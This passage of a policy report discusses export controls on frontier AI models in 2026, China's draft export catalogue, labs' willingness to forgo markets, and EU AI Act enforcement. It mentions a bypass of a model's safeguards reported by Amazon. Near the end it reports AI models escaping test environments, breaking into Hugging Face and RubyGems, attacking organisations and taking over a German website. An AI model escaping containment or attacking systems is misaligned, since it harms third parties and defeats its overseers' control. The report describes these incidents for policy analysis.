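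Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If so, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence for its own view. Rasser notes that it's unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims before Lutnick acted.

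### How the restriction ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Even after the formal controls ended, the company was still working out with the government who else could have it.

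Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime. It blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The company also made four commitments:

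1. to give officials early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test it;
2. to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and misuse;
3. to set aside people and computing power for joint research and government testing;
4. to work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of a bypass. The scale covers how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right.

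Anthropic and the government had already been doing some of this work for nearly two years, so the order did not produce all of it. It is more telling that none of the four commitments limits the size or abilities of a future model, although the government had shut down the company's best products and could have kept them shut. The commitments are close to what this report calls deployment rules. The government settled for testing and information even though it had far more power over a lab than the EU has and took its security worry seriously.

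### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports". Under those rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country, so the order could cover a foreign engineer in Anthropic's offices.

It is much less clear whether the law applies to the customers. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner prompts a model on an American server. On that view, the government could stop Anthropic from shipping the model's weights abroad, but not from letting foreigners use the model on American servers.

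The government could reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If the model explains to someone abroad how to break into a particular system, it sends sensitive technical information across the border, even though the model itself stays in the country. But this argument applies only to answers of that kind, and the order covered every use of the model, including help with a cover letter.

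On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the order exceeded any legal authority the government could plausibly cite. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which would let it argue that the case was moot, as the government had done in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case. Unless a court rules on whether the order was lawful, the department can send a similar letter to another lab.

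Labs also have reasons not to sue. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Bove points out that open hostility from the administration could have hindered the listing. November's rule on remote access to chips carries less legal risk, because the chips themselves do cross borders.

### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It created a clearinghouse for federal agencies to handle information about software vulnerabilities. It also gave the administration until August to produce standard benchmarks for the security risks of new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Officials therefore had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's findings were when they received them.

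Rasser argues that this left them with only emergency export controls and private pressure, both blunt tools. He proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with new legal powers for emergencies. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and open process.

Private pressure was enough to limit OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. In the last week of June, after a government request, the company released the model only to a small set of approved customers. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei, by contrast, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

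The two cases are the best evidence so far for the argument's fourth premise, that a government can make its labs give up customers or that the labs will agree to do so. One lab obeyed an order it thought was mistaken, and the other complied with just a request. It is less clear whether either would give up a market for more than a few weeks.

### Did Washington give up the world market?

Taken at face value, Lutnick's letter strongly supports the third premise, that a government will put its strategic stake above a market. In one afternoon Washington cut off every foreign customer from the country's strongest models. It made no exception for Britain, Japan or the EU, although another part of Lutnick's department was running a programme to sell them American AI.

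The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because the order affected two models that had been out for three days and customers could go back to Opus 4.8, though Garicano and Grimm found it "painful to use" after Fable. Even if Anthropic had lost all its European profit for the 18 days, at the earlier example's rate of $7 billion a year, the loss would have been about $345 million. A government that valued a decisive advantage at $5 trillion would accept that loss to avoid a fall of 0.007 percentage points in its chance of gaining the advantage. Officials did not know on 12 June how long the order would last, but they could end it whenever it became too expensive, so we can infer much less from it about what they were willing to lose than we could from a permanent ban.

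Garicano and Grimm, writing within days of the order, doubt that foreigners were the target. They read the early reports as suggesting that the administration wanted to take Fable 5 away from everyone, including Americans, and that export controls were the easiest way to do it. Several facts fit this reading. An American could have used the bypass as easily as a foreigner. Politico reported that officials had asked Amodei to withdraw the product altogether. The known technical fix was a classifier that applies to every user, and a better classifier would not have removed the danger if the danger had been foreign access itself. Anthropic announced no nationality check, and Axios found it unclear what, if anything, the company had done to keep foreigners out.

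Mythos 5 fits this explanation less well, because American organisations regained access first and foreign ones had to wait for further talks. It is the version with fewer safeguards, so foreign intelligence agencies would presumably be most interested in it. The US government may have cared a lot about who used Mythos 5 but little about who used Fable 5. Or it may have been quicker to approve organisations it already knew.

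Another possibility is that Washington did mean to shut foreigners out, but backed down because it risked losing them to Chinese models. Axios reported at the time that China was getting closer to a competitor to Mythos, and that its open-weight models already rivalled Opus 4.8. The longer foreign customers went without Fable 5, the more reason they had to try those models. When Lutnick announced the reversal, he spoke of strengthening "America's leadership in AI".

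I find this the weakest of the three explanations, since nobody in the government is on record as blaming lost sales, and 18 days is very little time for large customers to change supplier. A government worried mainly about losing business to rivals would also have been unlikely to ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in the same month. Foreign competition may instead have mattered because it made the ban ineffective. If Kimi K2.7 could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, the ban was protecting almost nothing, and officials could drop it without considering lost sales. The history of the encryption controls is ambiguous in the same way.

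In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Rasser says that some would call the June order retaliation, though his own argument doesn't depend on that. If the order were retaliation, it would not be evidence about the value of military advantage.

Better records could separate the three main explanations. The table sets out what each one predicts.

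| Evidence | Washington wanted to deny foreigners | Washington wanted a general shutdown | Lost sales forced the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts of Lutnick's letter | Treat foreign users as the danger | Discuss how to stop Americans too | No clear prediction |
| Requests for licences to serve allies | Refused on security grounds | Set aside until the bypass was fixed | Granted faster as complaints grew |
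| Officials' messages before 30 June | Discuss which foreigners to trust | Discuss tests of the new classifier | Discuss cancellations and Chinese rivals |
| A later order to a lab that can check nationality | Americans keep the model | Officials ask for more than a foreign ban | Ends sooner when rivals are close |

The scenario in the last row may become real. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their internal tools call on a controlled model, in case the government bars foreigners again. Once companies can separate foreign users from American ones, a ban on foreigners will no longer deprive Americans of the product or the lab of its domestic sales. The June order was expensive for Anthropic largely because it had no system for doing this. Garicano and Grimm also expect future restrictions to be narrower, which would make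 them less disruptive and therefore easier for Washington to keep in place.

A general shutdown best explains the treatment of Fable 5 on the available evidence. The June 2026 episode is therefore weak evidence that Washington values military advantage above foreign markets. It was still bad for Europe's bargaining power. Garicano and Grimm hope that heavy European use will make American restrictions less likely, but having very many foreign users did not prevent this one. The EU's threat to exclude a lab also depends on the lab being free to sell, which Anthropic was not for 18 days.

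### "Trusted partners"

The June letter made no distinction between a hospital in Germany and a military laboratory in China. One idea raised at the G7, the group of seven large democratic economies, is to treat some countries as "trusted partners", which would presumably keep access to the most capable models when others lost it. Rasser's proposal would similarly have allies come to accept one another's security reviews.

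A list of exempt allies would let Washington cut off its rivals at little commercial cost, because most of the foreign revenue that labs stand to lose comes from rich allies. Those allies would gain more dependable access, but Washington could revoke it, and a European regulator would have to consider that before threatening an American lab. This is close to Leicht's idea of trading access for allegiance.

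Mutual recognition could work out better for Europe, because it would give European testers something to offer. Labs would save time on each release if they could satisfy Washington with a test done in Europe, or the reverse. Europe would first need testers whose results American officials would trust.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which has two parts with different legal force. The larger part is a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China bans or restricts. Of these 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November, and China seems not to have published a final catalogue by early December.

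The other part has applied since the day of publication. Until the new catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers one of the listed technologies abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. This includes deals that were already under way. The company must state the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. According to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with the ministry's spokesperson, the aim is to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks in the meantime.

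The draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. So Beijing was worried about much the same abilities as Washington had been in June. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what the state classes as "core data".

For large models in general, the draft restricts the core technology if it meets any one of three conditions, as the journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains:

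- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- the model ranks among the world's top ten.

The limits on operations and parameters can apply to different models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. A model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters for each token would reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. If this model used a tenth of them, it could train on more than 80 trillion tokens before it reached that limit, but its size alone would bring it under the controls. The ranking test is less predictable, because a model can enter or leave the top ten when another developer releases a new one.

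Three Chinese models exceed the size limit, according to 荣: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit but ranks in the top ten. The draft has little practical effect on most of these models because it exempts technology that is already public, and DeepSeek has published its model's weights. The exemption does not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

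The rules also depend on how a foreign customer gets the model. The table summarises the ministry's explanation, as given in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua.

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, a website or a connection to other software | Not controlled |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not controlled |
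| Weights that are already public | Not controlled |
| A new open release | Automatic licence |
| Installed abroad on the Chinese company's own cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed abroad on someone else's servers | Ordinary export licence |

Beijing therefore drew roughly the line that the Harvard analysis supports for American law, so a foreigner who uses a Chinese model online has not imported it. Beijing loses little control because the company can still cut the customer off. This approach also preserves foreign revenue, which Lutnick's order did not.

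### Keeping the customers and the technology

The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead presents it as part of China's competition with the United States. A more specific cause was probably the case of Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and banned the purchase in April 2026, and Manus called off the deal in August. 荣 says the case pushed Beijing towards formal export rules.

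China, too, has given up money from AI to keep control of technology, although the loss fell on Manus's owners and not on the state. It has been much more lenient with ordinary foreign sales. Chinese companies had reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls while the ministry was still consulting them, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) details the account's explanation). The account also said that AI companies could carry on selling "as usual", as quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

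The quick registrations suggest that Beijing wants foreigners to keep using Chinese models. That helps the EU, whose threats against American labs are more believable if Europeans have an alternative. But a European bank could use a closed Chinese model online only by sending its data to a Chinese company. If the bank wanted to run that model on its own servers, the Chinese supplier would need an export licence. For sensitive work, this leaves mainly the open-weight models.

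The draft could later matter most for open releases. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that future open releases would need a licence, though it would be granted automatically, while models already published would not need one. If Beijing came to believe that a new model offered a real military lead, it could stop granting the licence without writing a new law. Under the draft, European "AI latency" would therefore depend partly on Beijing's permission for each new Chinese open-weight model above the thresholds.

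## Whether the labs would give up markets themselves

The argument's fourth premise can be true in two ways. A government can force its labs out of a market, as Washington did to Anthropic in June, or the labs can share the government's aims and leave without being ordered to. Anthropic did something like this in September 2025, when it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies worldwide. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares.

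### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's terms already excluded users in China, but Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries in other countries, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The update introduced a rule based on ownership instead of location. Anthropic argued that China can compel companies under its control to share data or help its intelligence services, wherever they operate. An executive told the Financial Times that the company wanted to limit China's military and intelligence use of its technology, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

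Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms cost it little at first. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If it was $300 million a year, that was about 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the time. But the cost of such a decision rises as the company grows. If the excluded customers had increased their spending as fast as the others, the ban would now cost Anthropic nearly $4 billion a year.

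OpenAI doesn't offer its products in China either, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. But in written Senate testimony that December, Chhabra (2025) said Anthropic was the only frontier lab to exclude companies by majority ownership. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore could presumably buy from another American lab, so Anthropic's rule may have moved some sales to its competitors without keeping much from China.

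Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the rule. A competitor can train its own model on Claude's answers, and Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warned investors about such copying and about future American rules that might stop it from serving customers linked to China. Anthropic may therefore have given up some business that it expected to lose anyway.

The buyers Anthropic excluded belonged to America's main rival. Refusing to sell to them could, at least in principle, protect an American lead, whereas refusing to sell to a German insurer would not. Anthropic's choice is therefore weak evidence about whether it would leave Europe.

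### How much Anthropic needs its sales

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times the figure a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss mainly to computing power rented at short notice. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

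About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). At the latest quarter's rate, the same share would come to $23 billion a year. The $14 billion of European sales in the earlier example would be about three-fifths of that, which is possible but may be too high.

Military work is tiny by comparison. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) values the Pentagon contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025 at $200 million. Anthropic could lose more than that by enforcing its own usage policies. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports the company's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking those policies. The table converts these sums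 into days of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $184 million a day.

| Item | Amount | Days of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract of July 2025 | $200 million | 1 |
| Yearly loss from excluding Chinese-owned companies (assumed) | $300 million | 2 |
| Sales to customers who broke the rules, January–September 2026 | $1.7–2.3 billion | 9–13 |
| A year's sales outside the United States, at the 2025 share | $23 billion | 122 |
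| Spending commitments | $895 billion | about 4,900 |

The spending commitments affect the cost of leaving a market. In the worked example, serving Europe costs the lab $7 billion a year. At present Anthropic could save that money by renting less short-term capacity, which is its most expensive. If this capacity costs 50 per cent more than the example assumes, leaving Europe would save $10.5 billion and the lab would lose only $3.5 billion. Anthropic plans to replace short-term rentals with long-term capacity that it must pay for even without customers. Leaving would then cost the full $14 billion, unless the lab found another use for the chips. The break-even Δp would rise from about 0.07 to 0.28 per cent, so the EU's leverage over Anthropic may grow as those contracts take effect.

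Anthropic could survive without Europe for some time. At the end of September, before its $81 billion share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Leaving Europe would cost shareholders more than it would cost the company in cash. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)), or about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors applied the same multiple after a permanent exit, losing $14 billion in yearly sales would reduce the company's value by about $310 billion. The earlier model's estimate for permanent exclusion was much lower, at $70 billion, because it left out the growth that investors are paying for. Some of the $310 billion would go to labs that stayed in Europe.

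Shareholders would find it hard to stop such an exit, however. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its leaders therefore have more freedom than most to give up a market, or to stay in one that their government wants them to leave.

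### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic used that freedom against its own government. In talks over how the Pentagon could use Claude, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, the wording that Hegseth's AI strategy requires in contracts.

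In February 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Hegseth had the company designated a "supply-chain risk", a label that Cody says the government had previously reserved for companies beholden to the Chinese or Russian government. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

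The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorised military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

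Losing the $200 million contract could hardly have forced Anthropic to give in. The label was a greater threat because it could drive away private customers, especially those that also work for the Pentagon. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports that the company asked the courts for quick relief. Yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The dispute may have slowed that growth, but it did not stop it.

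Anthropic doesn't oppose American military power in general. Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies should put America's national security first, and the company supports strict controls on chip sales to China. It agreed with Washington about denying AI to a rival, but not about how Washington should use AI itself. A lab with those views might willingly refuse a European demand that helped China, but it would have less reason to leave Europe over a rule it thought sensible.

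### Export controls as a punishment

Export controls are a stronger means of pressure. When asked in an October interview with The Information, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, agreed that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent and said the government had other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

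Michael's view matters because he is a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, responsible for the government's relations with the labs. He says Anthropic refused in June to withdraw Fable 5 and was under export controls within two hours. He was not a neutral witness, but his account supports the explanation that officials intended a general shutdown.

A threat to stop a lab from selling in Europe works only if the lab wants to keep its customers there. Both the EU and the United States can make that threat, so Europe's market gives Washington as well as Brussels some leverage over American labs. If the two governments made opposite demands, a lab would lose the European market whichever one it disobeyed. The American government could also punish it at home, so obeying Washington would usually be safer.

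Pentagon officials have shown little concern for the labs' losses. After the June order, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things were "simply more important than revenue cycles", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Her remark is better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than of what the whole government would sacrifice, because the Pentagon doesn't receive those revenues and the controls ended within three weeks.

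Anthropic has told investors that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. It could reduce that risk by complying with informal government requests, as OpenAI did when it limited the release of GPT-5.6. The government might then get what it wants without issuing another order, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a lab had given up foreign customers by choice.

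### Holding back models in late 2026

Labs also lose sales when they decide a model is too dangerous to release. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Two months later, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January.

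*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the announcement as part of a campaign for AI legislation, so the company had a political reason to publicise its restraint.

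The training delay is the kind of development limit that a lab would refuse, according to the argument, even if refusing meant losing a market. Anthropic imposed it on itself to improve its security and the alignment of its models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months.

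Others think the delay will achieve much less. Lifland (2026) and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains much of the gap between six weeks and a few days. If the group is right, the lab would give up very little strategically if a regulator demanded the same delay. Δp would be close to zero, and the lab would have little reason to leave the market.

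A lab may still accept a limit it sets for itself, even if it would refuse the same limit from a regulator. Anthropic chose the timing and can resume training if a competitor starts to pull ahead, whereas a legal limit might stay in force. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, rejects a general pause in AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He shares the strategic concern behind the argument's third premise, even though he is fighting his own government in court.

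Lifland would rather pause soon and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead would last. Amodei's position allows short delays that fit within the American lead, and a regulator might hope to get roughly that much delay from Anthropic without Chinese cooperation.

### Using a model instead of selling it

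Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who describe internal models that are far more powerful than anything on sale and hard to control even in tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists the options under debate: keeping future frontier models for internal use, selling outsiders limited access to narrower products, or ceasing to train more powerful models.

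The staff cite safety as the reason to withhold a model, but a lab could also keep one because it was worth more inside the company. A model that is good at AI research can help build its successor, and chips can't do that work while they are running the model for customers. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research. It added in November that it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

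To see how this would affect market leverage, suppose the lab in the worked example gives up its $14 billion of European sales and uses the same chips for its own research.

| Value of the research to the lab | Yearly loss from leaving Europe | Break-even Δp |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | $7 billion | 0.14% |
| $12 billion | $2 billion | 0.04% |
| $14 billion or more | None | Below zero |

In the last case the lab would leave Europe even if the rules there required only paperwork, since compliance costs money and brings in nothing the lab needs. It would probably stop serving many American customers too. Since the lab would rather not sell, no market could influence it by threatening to refuse its product.

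A regulator also has little to attach conditions to when a lab uses a model only internally. The AI Act covers some internal models, but it probably wouldn't cover one that did nothing except research in an American data centre. The EU could still regulate the products of that research. If a lab used a secret model to design medicines or write commercial software, it would want to sell them in Europe, and the EU could demand information about how it had made them. But the EU would find it much harder to use that demand to slow the model's development.

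For now, the labs' bills limit how far they can withdraw from markets, because research that may pay off in several years does not cover current costs. Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September would last about two years without any sales, and less if spending kept rising. Investors might fund a longer period of secret research if they expected an enormous reward, but they bought shares in a company whose sales were growing quickly.

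Neither lab has adopted an internal-only policy. Anthropic replied to Mills that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, while OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Selling narrower products would preserve some European leverage, but only over those products.

Export controls would also give the US government less leverage over a lab that used its AI only internally, since the lab would have no foreign sales to lose. But its staff and much of its computing power would still be in the United States, where the government could use other laws against it.

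## What the European Union has obtained from American labs so far

American labs still want European customers, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to punish those that break the AI Act. This is the most direct test of the argument so far, because the EU, a large market without a leading developer, is making demands of labs whose own government treats AI as a security matter. The labs have mostly cooperated, but the Commission has asked them for documents, explanations and access, and has not publicly asked for anything that would slow a model's development.

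### The Commission's powers

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Commission can use in sequence. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then tell the company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model, recall it or restrict its sale in Europe. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the same ceiling applies to a company that ignores an information request or gives a misleading answer.

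The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model ask for its weights, its source code and as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers did. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act.

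Of the Commission's powers, the power to ask for a model's weights is the most likely to affect a strategic stake. It is formally a condition of sale, but a copy of the weights in Europe is one more copy that a hostile intelligence service could steal. If Washington repeated its June 2026 order, a lab might need an American licence to hand the weights over and could be unable to obey both Washington and the Commission, as happened to Nvidia with the American and Chinese governments. Nothing public suggests that the Commission has asked any lab for its weights.

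The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers when these are not enough.

The evaluation unit that does this work had only 36 people a few days before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that more than 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Either figure is little more than one person for each of the 30 or more companies that the Commission questioned first. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Christoph).

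### Signatures, reports and replies

The European Union first obtained signatures to the Code of Practice from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta is the best-known company to refuse. The Code is voluntary, so Meta could refuse it without leaving Europe, but it must still obey the Act. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more questions.

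Companies had kept AI products out of Europe before the Commission could enforce the Act. Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard until July 2023, almost four months after it launched in the United States and Britain, because Ireland's privacy regulator had questions about it. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama model that can interpret images, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Both disputes were mainly about personal data. They show that a company may postpone or give up some European sales when rules are inconvenient, even if no government sees a military interest in the product.

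On 1 September 2026 the Commission said it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests were its first move under its new AI powers, and MLex reports that they went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how companies protect their models from attack, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so compliance was incomplete even with the least demanding duties. It did not name the recipients of the requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in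 close contact with them.

The Commission later asked about tests that had gone wrong. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Anthropic then said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission before the news became public.

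OpenAI had been less open about an earlier case. In May its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the company failed to send the report the Act required. The Commission did receive an incident report in September, after OpenAI agents took over a German website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). The new fines may have made OpenAI more careful, but the publicity about Hugging Face could have had the same effect.

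By October both labs had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the labs had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

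OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the Commission, but neither the companies nor the Commission has published the replies. A spokesperson said in early December that officials were still assessing them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that on 14 October, the day Virkkunen announced the European requests, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from the same two labs. Answering the EU therefore did not mean defying the US government, so a lab's cooperation is weak evidence of what it would do if the two wanted opposite things.

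### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Several lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to the escape, because it exempts research, testing and development, and neither lab had put the model on the European market at the time. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

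The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply throughout a model's life, starting with its large pre-training run. But a Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The two positions are compatible if a lab's duties begin before release but the Commission acts only when something goes wrong in Europe. Stanciuc reports that officials could also treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

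If the Commission wins this dispute, it will gain some influence over work inside the labs, where a threat to restrict sales is otherwise weakest. That influence would be narrow, because under the anonymous official's interpretation, a lab could still make its models as capable as it liked if it contained them properly.

### How ENISA got access to Mythos 5

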